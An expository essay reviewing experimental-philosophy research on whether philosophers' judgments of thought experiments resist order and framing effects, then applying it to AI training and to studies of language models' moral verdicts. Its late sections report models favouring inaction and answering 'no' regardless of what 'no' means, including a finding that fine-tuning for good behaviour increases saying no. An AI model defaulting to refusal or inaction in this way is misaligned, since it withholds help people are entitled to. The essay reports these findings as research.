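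These comparisons had little power to detect a benefit of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report an 80 per cent chance of detecting odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.5, but because of how they coded the groups, those ratios have to be raised to the fourth power to compare one group's order effect with another's. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, order would have had to multiply the odds of rating the stories alike by roughly three to five times as much in one group as in the other. Among philosophers as a whole, it multiplied those odds by only about 1.8, so the order effect could have vanished among the experts without the test reliably detecting the difference. The best evidence against this is that the experts' shifts tended to be larger.

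The main comparison between philosophers and other academics is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. If about half of each group read each order, the reported figures imply that the share of philosophers who rated the trolley stories alike rose from about 39 per cent when Switch came first to 53 per cent when it came second, while the share of other academics rose from about 33 to 60 per cent. The difference between these increases narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), and there was no sign of it in 2012, in the individual ratings or in the disaster choices. Order may affect philosophers a little less than other academics when they judge whether two cases are alike, but it clearly does affect them.

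Professionals in other fields have shown similar effects. Reyna and colleagues found in 2014 that intelligence analysts were *more* prone to the framing effect in the disease problem than college students. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014) mentioned research on Olympic gymnastics judges, whose scores depend on the preceding performance despite their training and constant practice.

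### Schwitzgebel's replies to critics

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued in Synthese that a changed verdict need not be an error, because someone who reads Push first may learn something from it that reasonably affects their judgment of Switch. Schwitzgebel replied in 2015 that specialists were unlikely to have learned anything relevant from a brief questionnaire about cases they already knew, and that the question about double effect came after all the stories, when both groups had the same information. The failed replication has weakened that second point. The framing results answer the objection better, because the 47-point gap appeared in the first disaster people read, before they could have learned anything from another one.

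Horne and Livengood also observed that perception is subject to order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agreed that the existence of an effect alone proves little, but argued that the size and frequency of such effects matter. He and Cushman had found them in every type of scenario they had tried, usually shifting 10 to 20 per cent of opinions.

The critics' last point was that a questionnaire is unlikely to change a philosopher's views for long. Schwitzgebel accepted this but said the worry was that philosophers' opinions may lean one way on one occasion and another way on the next. Rini had argued that philosophers who know the cases should report their settled answers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman added the questions about familiarity and stable opinions partly to address this critique.

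Most philosophers did not change their verdicts, so a commenter asked why those philosophers couldn't keep relying on theirs. Schwitzgebel replied that a person who resists order effects may still be open to other influences, such as mood or the views of whoever they are talking to. Even a 20 per cent chance that each verdict is unstable is a problem for an argument that depends on several. With five independent verdicts, the chance that all are stable is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

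### Brief verdicts and long arguments

Both studies measured how steady people's verdicts are on stories that take about a minute to read and judge. Neither included an intelligence test, so they can't show whether more intelligent philosophers are steadier. The comparison group in 2015 was also highly educated, with 87 per cent holding doctorates, and probably differed from the philosophers more in training than in general intelligence. The results are evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from order and framing effects on this task. Stanovich and West's finding that students with higher test scores were no less prone to framing effects is better evidence about intelligence.

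The researchers also didn't ask anyone to develop an argument. A philosopher who writes about trolley cases may spend months on a paper, consider dozens of variations, and answer objections from colleagues. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the problem famous, changed her mind in 2008 about whether it is permissible to divert the trolley, after more than twenty years of thinking about it. Her change of mind is very different from changing a rating because of the previous story. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order of the cases would affect Thomson's verdicts, although they have no evidence that the effect disappears at any level of expertise.

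Long arguments might still be unreliable if they start from unstable verdicts. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that the profession's view of the Loop case could be an accident of history, because Thomson introduced it alongside the ordinary trolley case. When he presented a version of Loop to students after a case like Push, most of those willing to give an opinion said that killing the one person was impermissible. If he is right, a whole literature could have started from an order effect, and careful reasoning afterwards would not have corrected it. In a preliminary, unsystematic look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the conclusions they reach.

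### Training and testing AI systems

Neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor instructions to consider other versions of a case before answering detectably steadied philosophers' verdicts. These results matter for competence by default mostly because language models can have the same two advantages. A model trained on philosophical writing has read about the trolley problem many times, and developers can easily instruct it to consider other versions. Models may respond to both differently than philosophers did, so developers have to test whether either is enough instead of assuming it.

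The results also bear on the plan to have philosophers grade an AI system's work. If a grader reads an answer about Push before one about Switch, the order may affect the grades the system learns from. Developers can reduce this effect by giving different graders different orders and averaging the grades, but the average does not show which verdict is right. In the disaster problem, the average of 79 and 32 per cent is about 56 per cent in favour of the gamble, which is very little evidence about whether anyone should gamble. If most of the literature presents Switch before Push, a system trained on it would absorb the bias before any grader saw its answers.

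Developers who test for these effects by comparing separate copies of a system should write new stories with the same structure as the famous trolley cases, because a system could answer the originals consistently just by repeating what it has read. They could also test long arguments, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not, by having a hundred copies each write a full paper starting from Switch and another hundred starting from Push, then counting how many in each group defend the doctrine of double effect.

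## Later tests of philosophers' judgments

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers mainly on trolley problems, which most of them already knew. Critics questioned whether it was fair to compare them with people who had never heard of a trolley problem. Other researchers then tested philosophers on different subjects and with different irrelevant influences, and a group in Warsaw followed students through a degree. In these studies, philosophers seemed little better at resisting irrelevant influences, but somewhat better at understanding the cases.

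### Familiar cases

In 2015, Rini argued that the two groups had done different tasks. People who have never met the trolley problem must form an opinion on the spot. A moral philosopher has probably taught it for years, so the sensible response to a questionnaire is to repeat an opinion formed long ago, which the order of the stories shouldn't change. This would be true even if philosophers were no better than anyone else at judging cases and order had distorted their first reactions in graduate school.

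The order effects are therefore surprising whichever side is right about expertise, and Rini thinks a surprising result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. She compares it to an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead fish, and the analysis seemed to show its brain responding to pictures of social situations. (They were exposing a flaw in common statistical methods.) She considers four explanations for the order effects:

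- Some participants were not really experts, or did not know the cases.
- They answered too hastily to notice that they knew the cases.
- They had never formed an opinion, and chose an answer because the questionnaire required one.
- Their opinions really do change from one occasion to the next.

The expertise defence would be threatened only if philosophers' opinions changed without their noticing. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted moral theories to start from "considered judgments", which people hold steadily and with confidence. Philosophers who know they waver over the trolley problem would not treat their verdict on it as a considered judgment. Untrained people, at least, seem to have some sense of when they waver. In 2010, Jennifer Cole Wright found that the order in which people saw cases had less influence on judgments they felt confident about.

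In their second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about familiarity and stable opinions. The answers gave little support to Rini's more reassuring explanations, but the comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive.

Rini also suggests that philosophers might use their intuitions better than other people do, for instance by discarding those they recognise as distorted, even if their intuitions are no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly tested this with their question about double effect, and the apparent effect of order on philosophers' answers to it did not replicate. For a better test, Rini recommends surveying the same philosophers twice, asking how confident they are, and letting them answer "not sure". She thinks new stories wouldn't solve the problem of familiarity, because a story with the same structure as a famous case will remind philosophers of that case.

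### Epistemologists and fake barns

In 2016, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, of Ruhr University Bochum, published two experiments on judgments about knowledge, where the obvious experts are epistemologists, the philosophers who study it. Epistemologists and untrained people judged on a six-point scale whether the person in each story knew something. Three stories were inspired by the philosophical literature, one was a clear case of knowledge, and one was a clear case of ignorance (Horvath 2022, *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*).

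In a clear case of ignorance, about a little girl and a coin flip, only 3.8 per cent of the epistemologists agreed that the girl knew the outcome, compared with 33.8 per cent of the untrained participants. Horvath and Wiegmann then gave 178 more untrained people one of six versions of the story each, and 36 per cent still agreed. The untrained participants may have been making the mistake Ludwig described, of saying that someone "knows" when the person only feels sure.

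In a famous thought experiment, Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. According to the textbooks, epistemologists broadly agree that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, since any of the fakes would have fooled him. Horvath and Wiegmann's other stories, about a sculpture and about dollar bills, were similar. Contrary to the textbooks, the epistemologists were sharply divided, and on average they said that the person *did* know, as untrained people did.

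If these results are right, the textbooks report a consensus that the specialists do not share. A verdict could become standard because a few influential authors proposed it and others repeated it, without anyone counting how many agreed. Two experiments can't establish this, and later results for the sculpture story suggest the opposite. When Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier tested a version of the story on philosophers in general, the philosophers' average answer and the untrained participants' average fell on opposite sides of the midpoint.

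### Five framings

Horvath and Wiegmann next tested moral philosophers in a large online study, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting data. They chose five biases from research on decision-making, considering whether other researchers had replicated them, and wrote a moral story for each. The philosophers had at least a master's degree in philosophy and either specialised or claimed competence in ethics. Each participant read all five stories, either in the versions expected to raise agreement with a moral claim or in those expected to lower it.

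In one story, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl, standing on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but a fisherman is in the way. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. All of them had already read that diverting the shark would save the swimmers and kill the fisherman.

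In the table, a clear effect met the usual test for statistical significance, and a weak effect met only a more lenient test for a shift in the predicted direction.

| What differed between the versions | Untrained people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The claim mentions those whom an act saves, or the one whom it kills | Clear | None |
| The options in a risky choice mention lives saved, or lives lost | Clear | Clear |
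| People think of the same gain or loss as part of a different total | Weak | Weak |
| A further, less attractive option is available | Weak | Weak |
| The story is about "you", or about someone else | None | None |

The risky choice was a version of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, so a second research group has now found that the problem's wording sways philosophers. The wording's effect was the largest in the study.

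The philosophers' apparent advantage on the shark story is much less certain. Wiegmann acknowledged that the effect on untrained people would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of stories tested. He still expected it to replicate, because other research had found it in untrained people. But a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The true effects could be similar, with one result just reaching significance and the other just missing it. Across all five stories, the wording had a somewhat larger effect on untrained people than on philosophers, but chance could explain the difference.

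A reader suggested that the wording about the shark might be relevant, because "saved" and "killed" could hint at what Carl intends. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants the fisherman dead. The reader then argued, more convincingly, that acts described as killings usually are worse than acts described as rescues, so people who react to the word may be following a good rule in a case where it fails. Wiegmann agreed that this was possible. If so, the philosophers would have done better because they understood the story and didn't need the rule.

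Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers resist. An expertise defence might still work for particular biases, but only if tests of each one show that philosophers resist it.

### An effect that disappeared

The story about "you" or someone else followed up an earlier result. In 2013, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich had asked conference attendees with doctorates in philosophy about the trolley problem and a case in which an innocent man called Jim can save a group of captives from a paramilitary force only by shooting one of the captives himself. Some participants read about another person facing the choice, and others imagined facing it themselves.

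Rini reports that the philosophers approved of the act more often when they imagined doing it themselves. In one case 36 per cent approved, against 9 per cent of those who read about someone else, and in the other the figures were 89 and 64 per cent. Undergraduates had approved more often when somebody else had to act. Tobia and his colleagues took both patterns as bias, since who does the act almost never matters to whether it is right. The reversal should have been a warning that the bias might not be real, because a real bias that ran in opposite directions in two groups would be hard to explain.

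Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, although their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one. Another attempt to replicate the effect also failed. In a companion experiment, Tobia and two colleagues reported that the smell of a disinfectant influenced the moral judgments of both philosophers and non-philosophers. That finding looks equally doubtful, because psychologists have repeatedly failed to reproduce results like it.

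These failures remove some of the evidence against philosophers. They don't affect the evidence for order effects or for the effect of the lives-saved wording, both of which researchers have found in more than one sample of philosophers.

### Immune experts and informed experts

Most of these studies test whether irrelevant details sway philosophers less than other people. In 2022, Schindler and Saint-Germier called people who are swayed less "immune experts" and distinguished them from "informed experts", whose judgments are better for some other reason. An informed expert could be as easily swayed by wording as anyone else.

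An example with partly invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose irrelevant details reverse one verdict in ten, for philosophers and untrained people alike. Suppose also that misunderstanding reverses 34 per cent of untrained people's verdicts and 4 per cent of philosophers', roughly as in the story about the coin flip. If the two kinds of error are independent, and cancel out when both occur, untrained people will be right 63 per cent of the time and philosophers 87 per cent. Irrelevant details affect philosophers just as much as untrained people in this example, but the difference in accuracy is still too large to ignore.

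Schindler and Saint-Germier tested this idea on 484 philosophers and non-philosophers, using six thought experiments from theoretical philosophy. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly in three of the six. The researchers also tested how well participants interpreted the stories, such as whether they could judge if the situation was possible and which details mattered. The philosophers were only slightly better at identifying relevant details.

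This supports the idea of informed expertise, though not a very strong version of it. That support also depends on philosophers having identified the right details. They probably have in most stories, because a philosopher who invents a case knows which feature is supposed to make the difference. But the intended feature may not be the one that matters, and then a well-informed reader will make the same mistake as the author.

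Horvath is more pessimistic and calls philosophers' expertise in judging cases "largely a myth". He first considers whether philosophers are masters at it in the way that some people are masters at chess. A chess master rated 2400 loses to an average club player rated 1800 in about 0.6 per cent of games. No comparable gap separates philosophers from other people. For instance, when Machery asked whom the name "Gödel" refers to in the story about the stolen theorem, 83.9 per cent of philosophers of language gave the answer that most philosophers favour, as did 76.9 per cent of untrained people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Williamson had already pointed out that nobody claims philosophers surpass undergraduates as grandmasters surpass beginners, so the chess comparison sets a stricter standard than the expertise defence needs.

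Horvath finds little evidence that philosophers are immune to such effects. In a 2019 study, Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would provide a lifetime of happy but illusory experiences. The philosophers were somewhat more consistent than other people about whether to plug in, but 29 per cent still contradicted themselves. In another study, Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists a version of the trolley case in which they could either push someone onto the track or do nothing. Other ethicists were also given four intermediate options. The extra options significantly changed the ethicists' judgments of the original two, but the change among untrained people was not significant.

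Horvath suspects that immunity is mostly a by-product of mastery. In a 2008 study, an order effect misled chess masters but not grandmasters. If immunity comes only at the highest level of skill, philosophers are unlikely to have acquired it. But informed expertise doesn't need this kind of mastery, so his argument is much weaker against Schindler and Saint-Germier's position than against the usual expertise defence.

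### What a philosophy degree changes

All these studies compare people at one moment, so they can't show whether training made philosophers different. People with unusual intuitions might choose philosophy, or students who disagree with their teachers might leave. In the Warsaw study that Daily Nous summarised, Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel therefore surveyed the same 226 philosophy and cognitive science undergraduates up to seven times over three and a half years. Each time, the students gave verdicts on the same ten thought experiments and rated their confidence. The researchers combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a score from −5 to +5.

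At the start, the two groups gave similar answers to a version of Gettier's case, and most students in both groups already denied that the person had knowledge. One semester later, the philosophy students denied it much more firmly, and the gap between the groups had widened by about 2.3 points. In the fake-barn case, the philosophy students went from saying that the person knows to denying it, a shift of about 1.9 points. Their epistemology class covered both cases that semester. Selection can't explain these changes, because they happened after the philosophy students arrived.

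Other cases moved little or in unexpected directions:

- **The happiness machine.** Classes did not cover Nozick's thought experiment, and neither group's answers changed.
- **Truetemp.** A man has an implant that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know why he has them. Classes didn't cover this either, and only the cognitive science students showed a steady trend.
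- **Twin Earth.** A liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Philosophers usually say it isn't water. Classes did cover this, but both groups became slightly *less* inclined to give the standard answer.
- **The violinist.** You wake up connected to a sick violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Philosophy students became more willing to say that you have a duty to stay connected, and then changed back.

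Maćkiewicz and his colleagues concluded that students mostly adopt beliefs about particular cases, because a general skill at judging cases should have improved their answers to all the cases, and a skill at epistemology should have improved their answers to Truetemp.

The evidence does not quite rule out that the students gained understanding instead of just remembering the accepted answers. A student who understood why lucky true beliefs aren't knowledge would also have changed position on the Gettier case and the fake barns in the same semester. To tell understanding from memory, the researchers would have needed a story about luck that no class had discussed. The Truetemp case doesn't serve this purpose, because the man's beliefs are reliably true. The cognitive science students also took some philosophy courses, which may have hidden part of the effect.

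In their first semester, the Warsaw students learned to say that people surrounded by fakes lack knowledge, but the epistemologists in Horvath and Wiegmann's study said, on average, that such people have it. If both results are right, the students were learning a verdict that many of the people best placed to judge it don't accept.

### Personality and free will

Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely have studied how personality influences philosophical judgments, an effect that no change of wording would remove. In a 2011 study with Eric Schulz, they asked whether people can act freely in a universe where earlier events settle everything. Compatibilists say yes and incompatibilists say no. Extraverted people, especially warm ones, tend to give the compatibilist answer.

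To see whether expertise weakens this link, the researchers gave German participants a personality questionnaire, a story about such a universe, and a ten-item test of knowledge about free will. One item asked whether Jean-Paul Sartre believed in free will. Participants gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so guessing would give an average of zero.

People who knew more were more likely to be incompatibilists, and knowledge accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in their answers. Warmth accounted for another 5 per cent or so, roughly as much as in untrained people. Feltz and Cokely conclude that expertise changes people's opinions without removing the influence of personality.

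However, the average score on the knowledge test was apparently about 1.5 out of 10, lower than the 2.9 that philosophy graduate students averaged when the researchers first tried out the test. The sample therefore probably contained few people whom philosophers would call experts on free will. The researchers found no sign that warmth had less influence on those who knew more, but with so few knowledgeable participants they would probably have missed such a difference. An influence of 5 per cent is also small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22, so personality leaves most of the disagreement about free will unexplained.

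### Are intuitions stable after all?

Knobe (2021) argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that the evidence shows judgments to be largely stable across cultures and small changes of situation. Early experimental philosophers had expected wide variation. Knobe says that he would have predicted the wrong result in every experiment he reviews, and that he has no idea why people's intuitions are so stable.

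Knobe distinguishes how much people disagree from how their disagreement is distributed, and he does not claim that their intuitions are mostly right. In a very large cross-cultural study by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues, 47 per cent of participants gave the compatibilist answer about free will and 53 per cent the incompatibilist one. If the question has one right answer, at least 47 per cent were wrong. These figures could arise if some countries were almost entirely compatibilist and others almost entirely incompatibilist, or if people everywhere were about evenly divided. Knobe thinks the second pattern is generally closer to the truth, and that people everywhere have the same conflicting tendencies.

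If people's intuitions depended on where they grew up, philosophers would have reason to distrust consulting intuitions. But if two processes in everyone's mind conflict, psychologists might show that one of them involves a confusion, which would be evidence for the answer the other supports. Knobe doesn't say whether such arguments succeed, and researchers still dispute which of the two intuitions about free will comes from a mistake.

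Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, reply to an earlier paper in which Knobe made a similar case about demographic groups. They call his account seriously mistaken and his portrait of recent research radically misleading. Knobe had relied on 30 studies with 12,696 participants, whereas Stich and Machery cite 100 studies that report differences between populations, with more than 40 million participants in total.

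These totals don't settle the dispute. A list of studies that found differences gives little indication of how many found none, and a study with a very large sample can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country and 60 per cent in another say that Smith lacks knowledge. Stich and Machery can count this as a difference, while Knobe can count it as agreement because most people in both countries give the same verdict. Philosophers who rely on the verdict need to know how large such differences usually are and whether they concern the cases that matter most to their theories.

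Knobe's (2025) blog post *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* applies the same idea to wording. Psychologists once believed that trivial details, such as a dirty desk or a warm drink, could transform people's judgments. Most of that research on priming has failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. Knobe therefore thinks it was a mistake to treat both as evidence that almost anything can sway people's judgments. He suggests that people who show framing effects have steady intuitions that contradict each other.

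He finds the same structure in problems of moral luck, such as the case of the two drunk drivers. One intuition is that the driver who hits a tree deserves fairly little blame, another is that the driver who hits a girl deserves a lot, and a third is that luck alone can't make such a difference. These intuitions can't all be true, even though all three can be steady.

Philosophers should find this account more encouraging than the older one. Someone whose intuitions contradict each other can discover the conflict by comparing the two descriptions, then argue about which intuition to give up. The account explains the disease problem well, since the two versions use different words, but it explains order effects less well. Everyone read the same Switch story, so a harsher verdict after Push looks more like a judgment that shifts. Knobe could reply that the shifts were modest and that he denies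 only dramatic instability.

On 30 July, Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Hannikainen and Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a five-minute study of thought experiments. Participants would see afterwards how philosophers and non-philosophers had answered each question, but the announcement included no results. A direct comparison of the two groups would be most informative if it included cases that philosophers don't already know.

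### Advantages of training and widely read AI systems

The advantages of philosophical training that have held up best have little to do with resisting bias. Epistemologists rarely make elementary mistakes about what counts as knowledge, and philosophers are slightly better at telling which details of a story matter. Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophers are also, on average, more reflective and better at logical reasoning, although part of that difference exists before they start their training. Philosophers have shown no dependable advantage in resisting the effects of order or of wording about lives saved and lost. They may be better at resisting the effect of saving-or-killing wording, but that finding still needs to be replicated.

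Informed expertise is also the kind an AI system trained on a large share of philosophical writing is most likely to have. Its training data includes nearly every famous thought experiment, along with the standard verdict and the details the author considered important. If Schindler and Saint-Germier are right, this could make the system's verdicts better than an untrained person's, even if wording and order still affect its answers. Developers could then treat the remaining bias as a separate problem.

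Like the Warsaw students, however, such a system may only have learned the accepted answers. An evaluator could test this by changing one detail of a case. Anyone who denies that Henry knows he is looking at a barn because there are fake barns nearby should change their verdict if the fakes are removed, but not if the real barn is repainted. A system that had only memorised the standard answer might still deny that Henry knows after the fakes are removed.

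Developers can also run a better version of the Warsaw study on AI models than anyone can run on students, because they wouldn't have to worry about who chose to study philosophy or who dropped out. They could train one copy of a model on writings about knowledge and luck, keep those writings from an otherwise identical copy, and test both on the published cases and on new stories about luck that appear nowhere in the training text. If the first copy gave better answers only on the published cases, it would have learned the verdicts on those cases. If it also gave better answers on the new stories, it would have learned something more general, although someone would still have to decide which answers are better.

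An AI system trained on books also learns the errors in those books about what philosophers think. It would probably repeat the claim that epistemologists agree about the fake-barn case, although the specialists whom Horvath and Wiegmann surveyed were divided and leaned against the textbook verdict. Philosophers grading its answers might then mark down the textbook verdict, which the system had learned from their own profession's writing. Developers would notice this conflict only if they collected philosophers' verdicts anonymously and compared them with the published consensus, and philosophers have done this for only a few cases.

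## Language models given the same tests

Researchers can test whether the evidence from people applies to AI by giving language models the same tests. They have given models reworded or reordered moral dilemmas and standard tests of reasoning bias, and asked people to grade models' moral advice. Developers replace models faster than journals publish papers, so many results describe outdated systems. None of the studies below covers the most capable models of late 2026.

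### Answering no to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models tend to answer no to a question about a moral dilemma even when it is reworded so that no means the opposite choice. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If you answer no when asked whether you would leave the call to help, you should answer yes when asked whether you would stay on it instead. The models tend to answer no to both kinds of question.

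*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The pattern persisted in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

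404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing. On the Reddit conflicts, the researchers compared two questions, whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to do it. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

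Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction on more cases. In one case, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them, and the question is whether you will. Anyone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and anyone who doesn't should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times means the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

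| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
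| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. Answering at random would produce a consistent pair half the time, so the smaller Gemma and Llama models did worse than chance. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model was much more consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered no to both questions least often, but it also answered yes to both most often.

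Answering no both times is not always a mistake. Someone might refuse to intervene either way because they think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, or that the decision about the deer belongs to the friend. The figures therefore overstate the errors by an unknown amount. The roommate questions don't have this problem, because both are about the same choice.

Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 680 ambiguous scenarios in the roles of a utilitarian, a Kantian and defenders of three other moral theories. They kept the 218 scenarios on which at least one role consistently favoured the act and another consistently opposed it. On these, the eight models answered no to both questions about 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 17 per cent on a random selection of all the usable scenarios. The models were therefore less steady where moral theories seem to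 conflict, although Lee and colleagues identified those conflicts using a language model's version of the theories.

The researchers also tried four instructions. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to state a relevant moral principle first, reduced the double noes on average. Telling them to give a tentative answer and argue against it, or to imagine the reversed version of the case, increased them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers instructions similar to the last two, and the philosophers became no steadier. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model already leaning towards no then finds reasons for no. This explanation fits the tentative answer better than the imagined reversal, which came before any answer. The first two instructions also increased double yeses, so they partly replaced one bias with another.

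### What a "yes" contains

Seemingly trivial changes of format can alter a model's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to do this. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not stand.

Another example is *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem. In the original prompt, the model was told that it knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" When asked instead whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 per cent of the time. The replication put the original question to each model 1,000 times, which reduces the margin of error to about 3 percentage points, but only for that exact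 wording. Because each set of 1,000 answers comes from one model, this is more like asking one person 1,000 times than surveying 1,000 people.

The original wording also relied openly on what the model had read. The replication's author worried that naming the trolley problem might trigger a trained response rather than any weighing of lives, and so added a version that described the situation instead.

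Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, identified which features of a question affected models' answers. The study collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several levels of reasoning. A model might answer "yes" because it endorses what the question proposes, because it favors the word "yes", or because of where that option appears. To separate these effects, Huang asked both whether the model approves and whether it opposes, sometimes printed "no" before "yes", and also tested neutral labels such as A and B in place of the words.

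| Model, without extended reasoning | Total yes-or-no effect | Due to the word | Due to the position | Pull towards endorsing, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant in the question. Its total of −0.91, on a scale from −1 to 1, means that it was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when choosing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

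GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, would have passed an ordinary test, but with neutral labels it strongly tended to endorse whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency when the options were "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar tendency. Huang found some bias of this kind in every model and setting, and the newest models were not the most consistent.

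Huang also fitted a simple formula to the answers. Let θ be how strongly a model favours a course of action, from −1 to 1, according to separate questions with numerical ratings. Let *m* be how far the wording shifts the model, and *s* how gradually its choices change as θ rises. The probability of choosing the course is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

with plus for one wording and minus for the other. Suppose that *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent, a gap of 46 points. If it strongly favours the course (θ = 0.8), they are 99 and 95 per cent, a gap of only 4 points, although the wording pulls just as hard.

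A model can therefore look steady because the experimenter chose easy cases. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its point of indecision, and its overall effect was small because two large effects in opposite directions largely cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly responded to the words "yes" and "no", so it really was steady in that respect. People may also look steadier on easy cases, since Wright found that order had less influence on judgments they felt sure about.

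When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they nearly always chose one course of action. Two other models classified these decisions and agreed with each other 99.3 per cent of the time. These classifications correlated at about 0.87 with the tested models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. This suggests that the models have fairly stable moral opinions, which a forced "yes" or "no" distorts. If so, part of the difference that Cheung and colleagues found between models and people may come from the answer format. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a paper from November, still leaves open whether wording and order affect models more than people.

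### Reasoning biases and longer thinking

The original Cognitive Reflection Test is nearly useless for testing models, because the bat-and-ball problem and its answer appear in many texts that a model could have read. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and his colleagues tested models on a set of problems that included new ones of the same type. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarises their finding that earlier GPT models showed intuitive biases, which weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. On puzzles with a clear answer, more capable models seem to resist the tempting response, much as more able people do.

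Models do less well on a wider range of biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They found answers that fit the bias in 18 to 57 per cent of cases, and model size affected the results. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which models' medical recommendations were often more biased than those of practising doctors.

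Developers now train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If bias comes from answering too quickly, these reasoning models should be less biased. Kraishan tested this in October 2026 with 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, taken from the large set in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. The seven models included versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and Kraishan varied how much reasoning they could do.

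Reasoning did not make the models less biased. The irrelevant detail moved the reasoning models' answers further than those of comparable models without reasoning, by about 3 per cent of the answer scale, which could be chance. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer. But some of the reasoning was very short. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of words) whenever reasoning was on, however many Kraishan allowed. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 and was no less biased, but that is still brief compared with the reasoning a philosopher puts into a paper.

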